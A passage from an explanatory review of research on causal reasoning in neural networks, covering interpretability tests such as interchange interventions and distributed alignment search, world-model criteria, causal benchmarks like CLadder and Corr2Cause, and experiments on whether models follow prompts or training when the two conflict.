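But if those activations hold only the first digit, the swap turns 3, 3, 5, 2 into 4, 3, 5, 2. Neither pair matches, so the network also outputs "yes". Separating the hypotheses requires a different second input.

| Second input | Its own answer | After the swap, if the network stores whether the left pair matches | After the swap, if it stores the first digit |
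|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 6, 6 | no | yes | yes |
| 4, 4, 6, 6 | yes | no | yes |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say that at 100% the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions performed. The choice of interventions matters because testing only the first row of the table would give both hypotheses 100%.

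Networks seldom keep a result in one neuron, so researchers have to find the right combination of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between runs and rotates back. It trains the rotation to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Most objections to DAS arise because the rotation is itself a trained model.

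### A map that does the network's work

Sutter and colleagues prove that if we allow any reversible map in place of a rotation, the test becomes empty. For any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it too, some map makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart
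- for every possible answer, each layer has some pattern of activations that produces it
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the activations identify the input, so an unrestricted map can compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap and insert activations that produce that answer. The test then attributes the map's computation to the network.

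Their experiments suggest that such maps can also be learned. On the matching-pairs problem, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but with a flexible map the difference disappeared. The difference may therefore not show where the network keeps its intermediate results. Flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights, and 100% on untrained language models in a sentence-completion task.

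In practice the result is less sweeping than the theorem. The "first digit" algorithm stayed near 50% with every map the team used, probably because the maps were still too small. Held-out tests also help if they are hard enough. The flexible maps worked on new examples of the same kind, but accuracy was low on sentences with names absent from the maps' training data. A map that matched the network's own method should have worked on new names too.

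The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest language model tested, with 410 million weights, linear maps scored close to 100% only once the model itself had learned the task, as we'd want from a reliable test. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the maps should be linear but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may learn some of the task. And the restriction is right only if the network stores the relevant information linearly, an assumption that has to be justified by evidence from outside the test.

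### Many explanations of one small network

Even without a flexible map, several explanations can pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler logical steps can be combined to compute this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

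The network was small enough for the team to search exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits, parts of the network that did the whole job when cut out and run alone. On average, each circuit could be consistently read as a set of logical steps in more than 500 ways. The team also used causal abstraction to test two candidate algorithms, and both reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 different placements.

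Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though only up to about four functions. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

This resembles the survey, where models A, B and C all fit because we lacked experiments to tell them apart. Here the team knew every weight and could run any experiment, but the tests still did not settle how to translate the network's arithmetic into steps that a person would recognise.

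Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network. For many purposes it doesn't. If two explanations predict the same behaviour, an engineer can use either. But a claim about causal assumptions is supported only if the explanations that fit agree on it. If all of them include a variable for "exercise affects sleep", it makes little difference which neurons hold it. If one includes the variable and another contains only the division of 0.4 by 0.5, the claim is unsupported. The networks in the study were tiny, and nobody has shown that language models have the same problem to the same degree, or that they escape it.

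### Patches that create a new route

Patching can also make a network compute in a way it normally doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units.

| Hidden unit | Value | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | x | 1 |

Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is 0 for every input. We run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from a run on x = 5, but only along the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally. The two runs differ by 4 in unit 1, and the patch spreads this difference over both units, so the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched unit 3. Judging by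 the output alone, we would wrongly conclude that units 1 and 2 carry the signal.

The team found a similar case in GPT-2, using sentences that name two people and break off just as one gives something to the other, so that the right next word is the recipient's name. They used DAS to search for a direction encoding which name came first. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% would eliminate it.

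| What they patched | One layer's hidden neurons | The stream of activations that all layers share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the hidden neurons, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that normally can't influence the output, the pattern of units 1 and 2. In the shared stream, the effect survived, and other tests suggested that the model really used that direction.

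Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that valid representations will usually include some component that later steps ignore, so removing that component is an unfair test. When they apply this test to unit 3 in the toy network, only 20% of the effect remains, although everyone agrees that unit 3 carries the signal.

However, their 20% figure comes from patching with a direction that was shortened when part of it was removed, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. If the remaining parts of unit 3's direction and the misleading direction are rescaled to length 1, both transfer the whole effect, because only one direction can change the output of a network with a single output number. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from misleading ones in the toy network, and the GPT-2 results are better evidence.

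Wu and colleagues point out that in GPT-2 the suspect direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They would count that as finding nothing, since they routinely see much higher figures. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure, arguing that when several components contribute to one signal, a single component can matter without changing the final answer.

The first row of the table offers a simpler check, which Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose as a general standard in *Whose Effect Is It?* Patching everything at a place involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. They prove that when the activations are divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In a model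 judging film reviews, one direction found by DAS moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did, so the rest must have pushed the answer back by about twice the effect of replacing the entire input.

DAS normally trains on an objective that rewards ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of patching the whole representation instead, most of the excess disappeared. By this standard, the 46.7% in GPT-2's hidden neurons is suspect, because patching all of them did slightly worse than patching none. The direction in the shared stream also has a larger effect than patching the whole stream, though the gap is much smaller. Its location may well be right even if the size of its effect comes partly from the training objective.

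### What a "world model" has to be

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) set out conditions for saying that a network has a world model. The conditions are stricter than the evidence researchers often accept, which is that a probe works and a patch changes the output. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and controls the motors. The world is the living room, and the model might be the robot's position on a floor plan.

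A simple function, usually linear, must be able to recover the position from the network's activations. The world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover it from the camera image, since otherwise the input already supplied it. It counts as "emergent" only if no equally simple function can recover it from the output, since otherwise the task required the network to have it. It counts as "causal" only if it determines at least some aspect of what the network does. They expect a general-purpose model to meet these conditions only for some kinds of input.

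The "learned" condition is easy to overlook. Simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model doesn't by itself show that the model learned it. One suggested check is to pass the same input through a random function and test whether a probe also succeeds on the output.

Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their conditions for having a world model. A network could meet all of these conditions by representing who exercises and who sleeps well, without representing what would happen if someone started to exercise. Saying that a network has a world model in this sense is therefore a weaker claim than saying that it assumes exercise affects sleep, or that it has a causal model of the kind in Richens and Everitt's theorem.

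Jin and Rinard's conditions concern the process that generated the training text. They study language models trained on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The text gives the robot's first and last positions, and they train a probe to recover the positions in between. To separate what the language model encodes from what the probe learns, they compare this probe with one trained and tested on the positions under altered rules, for instance with left and right turns exchanged. If the altered rules are no harder to learn and the probe for the true positions scores higher, some of that probe's success comes from the language model.

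They also distinguish hidden facts that the training data determine from those that the data leave open. Suppose "put a marker" meant "jump to a random place", and "turn right" meant "go back, put a marker, then turn right". This would change the positions in between but not the final one. If the training text fits both sets of rules, it can't determine what happened in between. The arrow between exercise and sleep is likewise undetermined if a network has trained only on survey tables. To probe for that arrow, a researcher has to choose the labels. If the probe succeeds, the network separates the cases as the researcher does, but this is no evidence that the labels are correct about exercise.

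### When a finding holds beyond the experiment

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that Pearl's hierarchy applies to networks too. (This is a different Joshi from the one who trained Llama 2 on numbered events.) A probe gives observational evidence about the network, while patching gives interventional evidence, but only for the prompts and the kind of patch tested. Neither is enough to show that a component is necessary, or is "the" mechanism, because another route through the network might produce the same behaviour.

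The team classified 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. That count depends on how the team interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the count is better evidence of unclear writing than of false results.

Their larger point is that a finding may not hold outside the experiment. Probes fail on new kinds of text, and edits to a model's factual knowledge can disappear when someone rephrases the question. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. If sentiment and topic always change together in the test prompts, no analysis of those prompts can show which of them a direction represents. A finding should carry over to new cases if the experiment varied whatever distinguishes the rival explanations, but otherwise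 there is no reason to expect it to. So to find out whether a network assumes that exercise affects sleep, we need questions whose answers would be different if the two were only correlated.

### Checks for "this network assumes X causes Y"

Suppose a network answers as model A does, and researchers believe they have found the activations that represent the arrow from exercise to sleep. They reverse the arrow, much as Butkus and Kriegeskorte overwrote an arrow in their network. If the researchers are right, the network's answers to several questions should show the expected pattern.

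| Question | Before | After reversing the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| How many of those who exercise sleep well? | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| How many of those who sleep well exercise? | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| How many would sleep well if everyone exercised? | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| How many would exercise if everyone slept well? | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The last two rows test whether the edit changes the property it should, which Khorasani and colleagues call completeness. The first two test selectivity, or whether the edit leaves other things alone. An edit that only made the network predict worse outcomes with exercise would lower the first and third answers together. An edit that deleted the arrow, leaving only a hidden common cause, would change the third answer but leave the fourth at 0.5.

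A claim that passes should also survive these checks:

1. The pattern holds for other tables. An answer of 0.5 is also what we might get from a network whose information the edit had destroyed. If 70% of people in the survey sleep well, the third answer should change to 0.7.
2. The edit works on topics and wordings that played no part in finding it, such as fertiliser and crops.
3. The same search finds much less in a network with random weights, and in the original network when the labels are shuffled.
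4. The edit's effect is no larger than that of copying all the activations at that place from a run in which the network answered as model B does.
5. Removing the supposed arrow stops the network from answering as model A does. If nothing changes, there may be a second copy, or the network may not use this one.
6. The researchers put the best rival account through the same tests and it fails. Here the obvious rival is the network that only divides. It gives the right answer to the third question before the edit, but it would have answered 0.8 to the fourth.

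## Can the prompt supply the causal assumptions?

The prompt is the only place a user can add a causal assumption without training a network or altering its activations, and one sentence can be enough. If the user pastes in the survey table and adds "X was assigned by coin flip", the coin flip alone determined who exercised, so the answer is 0.8. If the user instead adds "a common switch drives both, and X does not affect Y", making everyone exercise changes nobody's sleep, so the answer is 0.5.

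Leaving out half of such a sentence can undo it.

| Sentence added to the survey table | Chance that Y=1 after do(X=1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| "X was assigned by coin flip" | 0.8 |
| "X affects Y" | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| "X affects Y, and nothing affects both" | 0.8 |
| "A common switch drives both" | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| "A common switch drives both, and X does not affect Y" | 0.5 |

The sentence about the coin describes how the data were collected, while the others state part or all of a causal graph. A prompt can also contain records of interventions. If it reports that 5,000 of 10,000 randomly chosen people slept well after researchers made them exercise, the answer is 0.5 and the survey is no longer needed. Worked examples give less direct evidence. A user might paste in ten other surveys, each with the result of a later trial, in which the raw comparison usually matched the trial result.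 To answer 0.8 on that basis, the network would still have to assume that exercise and sleep resemble those ten cases.

The prompt may also include the output of a tool. A language model could call DoWhy, a software library for causal inference, and get back an estimate of 0.8. But someone has to give the library a causal graph. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) also point out in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* that users of such libraries still have to choose a strategy and check its assumptions. If the language model drew the graph, the graph's assumptions came from the model's weights, even though the graph is now in the context.

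### Premises need rules

No sentence in the table states what an intervention does to a causal graph. The user could add that rule to the prompt, but the model would still need rules for applying it, so some of the rules have to come from the weights.

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network can learn such rules from demonstrations alone. They trained a transformer with 67 million weights from scratch on about 175,000 short texts. Each text listed the arrows of a small causal graph, asked whether one variable causes another, and gave the answer. The answers followed the transitivity rule, which says that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The training graphs were chains of three to six variables, some with a few arrows reversed.

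On a harder test, with longer chains, reversed arrows and the sentences in random order, one of the best versions was right 100% of the time for three variables and 76% for nine, compared with 99% and 90% for GPT-4. A network trained only on chains whose arrows all pointed forward scored 78% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%. This network had presumably learned something closer to a rule that earlier names cause later ones.

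The team also taught d-separation, a rule for reading independence from a causal graph. Two variables are d-separated, given some variables whose values we know, if every path between them is blocked. Knowing the middle variable of a chain, or a common cause, blocks the path through it. In model C, knowing W blocks the only path between exercise and sleep. A common effect, however, blocks a path unless we know it or one of its consequences. Exercise and fever both raise the heart rate. Even if the two are otherwise unrelated, once we know that someone's heart is racing, learning that they have just been running makes a fever less likely.

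The small network learned this rule less well. On branching graphs, its best version scored 70% with five variables and 52% with twelve, while GPT-4 scored 53% and 52%. Training an existing Llama model with 8 billion weights on the demonstrations worked better, raising its score from 47% to 80% with five variables and from 48% to 67% with twelve.

Like Lampinen and colleagues' recordings of experiments, the demonstrations taught a procedure that works on unfamiliar cases. But the procedure itself includes a causal assumption. Suppose exercise improves sleep by tiring people out and worsens it just as much by making them hungry at night. Then exercise causes tiredness and tiredness causes better sleep, but making people exercise doesn't change their sleep. Vashishtha and colleagues rule out such cancellations by assuming what they call stability, and they also assume no hidden confounders.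 A network trained on their demonstrations will apply transitivity whether or not the user accepts those assumptions.

### Rewarding correct answers

More recent work trains models on causal questions by reinforcement learning, which does not require demonstrations of the reasoning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and the optimiser makes the solutions that pass more probable.

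Chen and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights in this way on 3,500 questions. The questions give a causal graph and some probabilities, and describe a world "without any unmentioned factors or causal relationships". With that phrase, the premise "X affects Y" gives 0.8 instead of a range from 0.4 to 0.9. The model's accuracy on CaLM, an existing benchmark, rose from 27.2% to 93.5%, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's much larger o3. When another model reworded the questions, the average accuracy for the two reinforcement learning methods was still 85.7%.

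The comparison with o3 is less impressive than it looks, because the team generated the training questions by the benchmark's own method. The paper's worked example also has an odd answer key. In the example, appearance is "high" in 43.58% of cases when traffic congestion is low and in 5.11% when congestion is high. The question is whether, where congestion was low, high congestion would have made a high appearance more likely. By the ordinary meaning of the words, the answer is no, but the key has "yes" because it subtracts the two numbers in the opposite order. o3 scored 30% on this type of question and 84% on questions about average effects. If the rest of the key follows the same convention, some of the trained model's advantage comes from having learned it.

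Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, put a complete structural causal model of ten yes-or-no variables in each prompt, including every probability. The prompt therefore contains enough information to answer every question asked. Interventional questions, which are usually harder than observational ones, become easier because fixing a variable takes less calculation than working backwards from an observed value.

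For models with at least 7 billion weights, reinforcement learning worked better than training on the correct answers alone for observational and interventional questions. It also reduced errors such as treating an intervention as an observation. It did not help the model with 3 billion weights, which rarely got the calculation right before training and mostly answered without calculating afterwards. On counterfactual questions, the models never tried to infer the noise from the observations, even after training, and a hint in the prompt about how to do so made little difference to accuracy. So even a prompt that supplies all the premises and some of the method may not be enough if the model's weights don't enable it to do the calculation.

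The comparison also mixes two factors, because the models in the other group had to answer without writing out their reasoning. On both observational and interventional questions, a model with 32 billion weights did better when it reasoned step by step without further training than when it was trained to answer directly.

### CLadder and the missing graph

CLadder, released by Zhijing Jin and co-authors in 2023, is the best-known test of whether language models can use causal premises. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a program selects causal graphs and questions from all three layers of Pearl's hierarchy, computes the answers, and turns the graphs and questions into about 10,000 short stories. Each story states the graph and some probabilities, then ends with a yes-or-no question.

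In October 2026, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* reported scores on 9,866 newly generated questions.

| Model | Answering directly | With reasoning switched on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 71.0% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

When the researchers then deleted the sentences that state the causal graph and the background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, scored 87% after they trained it on surface features such as whether the first probability in the question is larger than the second. Comparing the first two probabilities correctly answers nearly every question about average effects, even when the story lists seven probabilities.

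They conclude that the models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of it in their training data. That is possible, but default assumptions could also explain the high score after the deletion. A model given no graph may default to a simple one, such as model A, which will often lead to the same "yes". If the user asks only whether exercise would make good sleep more likely, a model given the premise "X affects Y, and nothing affects both" and a model that defaulted to it will give the same answer. Under either explanation, the high score doesn't show that the answers depended on the premises.

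When the researchers deleted the probabilities instead, the models were still right 11 to 21 percentage points more often than chance. A little of this accuracy is legitimate, because some CLadder questions ask whether one cause of a common effect influences the other, which the graph alone can answer. It is harder to justify GPT-5.2's accuracy on one question falling from 100% to about 0%, over 100 attempts, when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working".

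The same models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactuals. The researchers see this as a failure to generalise. But scores stayed at chance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without reasoning, so there could also have been a problem with the set-up, which asked for a one-word answer. The random forest scored 79.1%, so the wording of CounterBench questions evidently gives away many answers too.

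### Corr2Cause

The Corr2Cause prompts in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) don't include the causal graph. Each prompt describes two to six variables and lists which pairs are correlated and which are independent, sometimes conditional on other variables. The model has to decide whether a causal claim follows. The claim counts as valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the list, assuming faithfulness and no hidden variables.

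With two variables, the problem is the same as in the exercise survey with only models A and B allowed, and none of the benchmark's twelve two-variable claims is valid. With three variables, the list can be more informative. If variables A and B are independent but both correlate with C, then both must be causes of C, because a chain or a common cause would make A and B correlate.

About 85% of the claims in the test set are invalid, so a model can get 85% accuracy by rejecting every claim. The usual measure is therefore F1, which gives that strategy a zero and is reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. In 2023, random guessing scored 20.4, GPT-4 29.1, and the best of the seventeen models 33.4. Training on the benchmark raised one model's score to 94.7, but it fell to 55.5 when the claims were reworded. A version of GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when the variables were called Z, Y and X instead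 of A, B and C. Neither the rewording nor the renaming changes what follows from the premises.

The most recent scores come from *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025), whose prompts also supplied the rules by outlining the PC algorithm, a standard method for turning a list of independences into a partly directed graph. One version put all the steps in a single prompt, and another split them across four, with a program passing the result of each step to the next.

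| Model | One prompt | Four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 70-billion-weight version | 48.6 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |

The weights stay the same within each row, so the gain must come from splitting up the instructions and from the extra computation this allowed. Differences within a column come from the models, since the instructions are the same. Current models would probably score higher, but the benchmark has been public since 2023 and may be in their training data. Axiomatic training on Vashishtha and colleagues' transitivity demonstrations also raised the 8-billion-weight Llama's score from 18 to 37, without any training on Corr2Cause itself.

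### Learning from examples in the prompt

Premises don't have to be sentences. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave small transformers a list of number pairs (x, y) generated by

y = βx + u,

where β is the same for every pair in the prompt and u is noise. The prompt then points to one pair and asks what y would have been with a different x. Suppose the list suggests that β is 2, and the chosen pair is (3, 7). The noise must have been 1, so with x = 5 the answer is 2 × 5 + 1 = 11.

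The networks learned to do this for new values of β, and their errors shrank as the prompt included more pairs. Transformers stripped of their attention layers did not learn it, because the task requires copying numbers from earlier in the prompt and a transformer can only do that with attention. Three older designs without attention, including the LSTM, did learn it, since they have other ways to carry information from one step to the next. With the total number of attention heads fixed at eight, deeper transformers did better, and so did transformers trained on more varied data.

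The prompt supplied β and the noise, but not the direction of the arrow or the way the noise enters the equation, which stayed the same throughout a network's training. The paper proves that when the noise can be recovered exactly from x and y, a counterfactual is just a transformation of the observed numbers. The original version of model A meets this condition, but the alternative version, in which some people sleep equally well with or without exercise, doesn't.

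A prompt can also convey a graph by example, though the evidence so far concerns graphs without causal meaning. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words produced by random walks on a hidden grid or ring, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before. The model learned to continue with a valid neighbour. It might have worked out the whole layout or only copied pairs of words that had already appeared together.

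When the prompt mixed walks from both layouts equally, the team could recover each layout from a separate part of the activations. When they copied the last activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt in late layers, the model's preference moved almost entirely to the grid, even for pairs of words that had never been neighbours in the ring prompt. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because those pairs could have appeared in the grid prompt, and a late activation may just carry over the next word the model had already chosen in that prompt. The team concludes that the model probably both learns the layout and copies pairs. In either case, an edge in the layout means only that one word can follow another, so the model has not learned what would happen after an intervention.

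### Unmentioned causes

Real prompts rarely specify everything, so a model has to fill the gaps. To study how models do this, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 language models the same eleven questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. The questions are about stories in which one effect has two independent causes, such as a racing heart caused by exercise or fever. The stories give no probabilities, so there is no single right numerical answer.

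The team summarised each model's and the students' answers with the formula

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that the effect occurs without either. Most language models answered as if b were low and the causes strong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect happened almost exactly when a stated cause was present. The students left more room for causes that the story hadn't mentioned.

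Most models also showed more "explaining away" than the students. Once we know that someone with a racing heart has been running, fever should seem less likely than if we knew they hadn't. The students lowered their estimate by only about 10 percentage points. The team calls this a bias, but the students may have assumed that unmentioned causes could also produce the effect. If each cause is present half the time and works half the time, and the effect occurs 40% of the time without either cause, the correct reduction is about 9 points. If instead the two causes always work and the effect never occurs without them, the correct reduction is 50 points.

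The students also treated one cause as evidence for the other even when they knew nothing about the effect, which is harder to defend because the story described the causes as independent. Most language models didn't do this. In a related study, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025), eight models did when they had to answer immediately. Step-by-step reasoning helped most of them but could make others worse. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), an earlier comparison of four models, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 were closer to the ideal answers than people were, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro were often further away.

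Dettki and colleagues also padded the stories with irrelevant text, such as mock Latin or a sentence about interest rates. This reduced explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. The padding contains no causal premise, so it would not have changed the answers of a model that relied only on the stated premises.

### Whose assumption is it?

Suppose a user pastes in the survey table, writes "exercise affects sleep", and gets the answer 0.8. The user may not realize that this answer also requires an assumption the model added, that nothing affects both exercise and sleep. The models in the collider study similarly treated the listed causes as the only ones. The answer can be called conditional on the user's assumptions only if those assumptions and the data are enough to determine it. Otherwise, the model should state what it added, give the range from 0.4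 to 0.9, or ask how the data were collected. Chen and colleagues built a test set for this by removing two necessary conditions from each problem, but their prompt specifies what to output if something is missing, which an ordinary user would not think to do.

The model must also have used the premises. An answer of 0.8 after "X was assigned by coin flip" isn't conditional on the coin flip if the model would have answered 0.8 anyway. It should change to 0.5 when the user describes a common switch and no effect, and stay the same when the user renames the variables or adds a paragraph about interest rates. (Whether the model will accept a premise that contradicts what it learned in training is a further question.)

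The rules of inference will still come from the weights, but the answer is no less conditional on the user's premises if those rules hold in every causal model the premises allow. The rule that do(X=1) removes all other influences on X meets this condition because it is part of what the notation means. Treating causation as transitive can add an assumption the user didn't supply. Suppose a user writes that exercise makes people tired and that tiredness improves sleep. If the network concludes that making people exercise would improve their sleep, it has assumed that no other effect of exercise cancels the benefit.

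## Which source prevails when training and prompt disagree?

Suppose a user tells a language model to assume that exercise has no effect on sleep, but the model was trained on a thousand articles by people who believed it does. The model should follow the prompt, because the user is asking what the assumption implies. If the user had instead pasted in an advertisement for a sleeping pill, the model's training might deserve more trust than the prompt. Most experiments on such conflicts accept either the answer based on the prompt or the one based on training, but not both, so a model can also score low because it interpreted the question differently.

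To find out which source a network follows, researchers need cases where the sources lead to different answers. The clearest cases are those where the correlation and the causal effect have opposite signs.

### When exercisers sleep worse but exercise helps

In models A, B and C, exercise either improves sleep or does nothing. A network that copies the correlation will at worst report a benefit that doesn't exist. Now suppose doctors recommend exercise to people prone to insomnia. Half the population is prone to it, and 80% of that half exercise, compared with 20% of everyone else.

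| | Sleep well with exercise | Sleep well without exercise |
|---|---|---|
| People prone to insomnia | 40% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 70% |
| Both groups together, as surveyed | 50% | 60% |
| Both groups together, if all exercised or none did | 65% | 45% |

This is Simpson's paradox. Exercisers sleep better within each group but worse in the population as a whole, because most exercisers come from the group that sleeps badly. If the survey doesn't record insomnia, exercise appears to lower the share of good sleepers by 10 percentage points, when it raises it by 20. The sign of a network's answer therefore shows whether it copied the correlation.

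### Fifty simulated worlds

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small transformers on simulated worlds and tested them on 50 with this property. Each test world is an SCM with 5 to 12 variables. A hidden confounder Z pushes X and Y in opposite directions, while X itself raises Y:

X = ρA tanh(Z) + √(1−ρ²) × noise

Y = −ρB tanh(Z) + C tanh(X) + noise.

The tanh function levels off for large values, and ρ sets the strength of the confounding (0.9 in the tests). In one sampled world, X and Y had a correlation of −0.86, even though raising X by one unit raised Y by about 0.53.

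The main network has 25.7 million weights. Its prompt contains a few records from one world and a question, such as what Y would be after do(X=0.5). An observational record lists the variables' values when nobody intervenes. An interventional record, which Xun calls a probe, lists the values after someone sets X. The network answers for five settings of X, and the slope of a line through those answers is its estimate of the effect. The estimate counts as correct if it is above 0.05, reversed if it is below −0.05, and flat if it is in between.

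With only four noisy probes, even a perfect line-fitter would get the sign wrong 26% of the time. Xun therefore averaged the answers over eight sets of records, which lowers that error rate to 9%.

The first experiment tested whether more interventional training data would help. Xun raised its share from 0 to 100% in six steps but kept only observational records in the prompts. The proportion of correct signs showed no upward trend, at 50%, 30%, 20%, 40%, 40% and 40%. The slopes more than doubled, from 0.169 to 0.384, but still pointed the wrong way. The networks learned to respond more strongly to interventions, but they took the direction of the response from the correlation.

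When a confounder is hidden and the prompt contains only observational records, nothing in the prompt reveals the effect. Most training questions were about pairs of variables without a hidden confounder, where the correlation has the same sign as the effect. The best guess is therefore whatever was most common among similar training worlds, as with the answer of 0.71 to the exercise survey. Xun also calls the shortcut "distributionally rational".

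The main comparison used three networks, all trained entirely on interventional questions but with different records in their prompts.

| Records in the prompt, in training and in the test | Correct | Flat | Reversed | Average ratio of estimated to true slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 | −0.288 |
| Observational and probes | 18 | 13 | 19 | −0.092 |
| Probes only | 41 | 5 | 4 | 0.418 |

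The four reversals in the last row are about as many as sampling noise alone would produce. The differences between rows are large, and they persisted when Xun retrained the second and third networks from new starting weights. But each network was tested with the same kind of prompt it had trained on, so the table can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the prompt.

### The same weights with different records

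Xun separated the effects of training and prompt by changing only the prompt of the network trained on mixed records. When Xun erased the observational records from it, the network got the sign right in 7 of 9 worlds. Its average slope ratio was 0.56, about the same as the probe-only network's 0.55 on those worlds.

Nine worlds is a small sample, but two larger tests support the result. In the first, the prompt had four probes and a varying number of observational records. The table covers the 37 worlds for which the network gave readable answers to every version of the prompt.

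| Observational records | Correct | Flat | Reversed | Average slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 31 | 5 | 1 | 0.472 |
| Two | 22 | 12 | 3 | 0.204 |
| Four | 17 | 9 | 11 | 0.037 |

The second test kept four observational records but changed their contents, with 33 usable worlds.

| Contents of the observational records | Correct | Flat | Reversed | Average slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
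| Real values from this world | 16 | 8 | 9 | 0.059 |
| Real values from another world | 21 | 6 | 6 | 0.192 |
| This world's values, scrambled to remove the correlations | 20 | 8 | 5 | 0.203 |
| Zeros | 25 | 7 | 1 | 0.378 |

Since the weights stayed the same, the changes in the prompt must have caused the changes in the answers. Records full of zeros did much less harm than real ones, so the contents of the records matter and not just their format. A world's own records may do more harm than another world's, but the evidence for this is weaker and the difference could be due to chance.

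Xun describes this as the observational records suppressing an ability the network has. A more ordinary explanation is that the network averages two kinds of evidence. A statistician with four noisy probes would also give some weight to the correlation if it had indicated the right direction in most earlier problems. Scrambled records look like evidence that X and Y are unrelated, which should flatten the slope, as it did. The network also isn't given any information that some records came from another world.

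If the averaging account is right, adding probes should shift the balance back towards the true effect. Doubling them from two to four apparently didn't, but the results for all 50 worlds were identical, with 18 correct, 13 flat, 19 reversed and an average ratio of −0.092 both times. Agreement to three decimal places is odd for two different sets of prompts, so this result needs repeating before it can count against averaging.

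### A learned expectation that effects are positive

The effect of X on Y was positive in all 50 test worlds, and Xun had built the training worlds that way too. A network could therefore have gotten all 50 signs right by ignoring its prompt and always predicting that raising X raises Y, so the probe-only network's 41 correct signs don't by themselves show that it used the probes. Erasing the observational records may also have helped partly because it let the mixed network default to that answer.

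Xun discovered the expectation by converting problems from CLadder, the benchmark of short causal stories, into the networks' own symbolic format. Many of these problems have negative effects. Xun then fitted the line

predicted effect = a × true effect + b.

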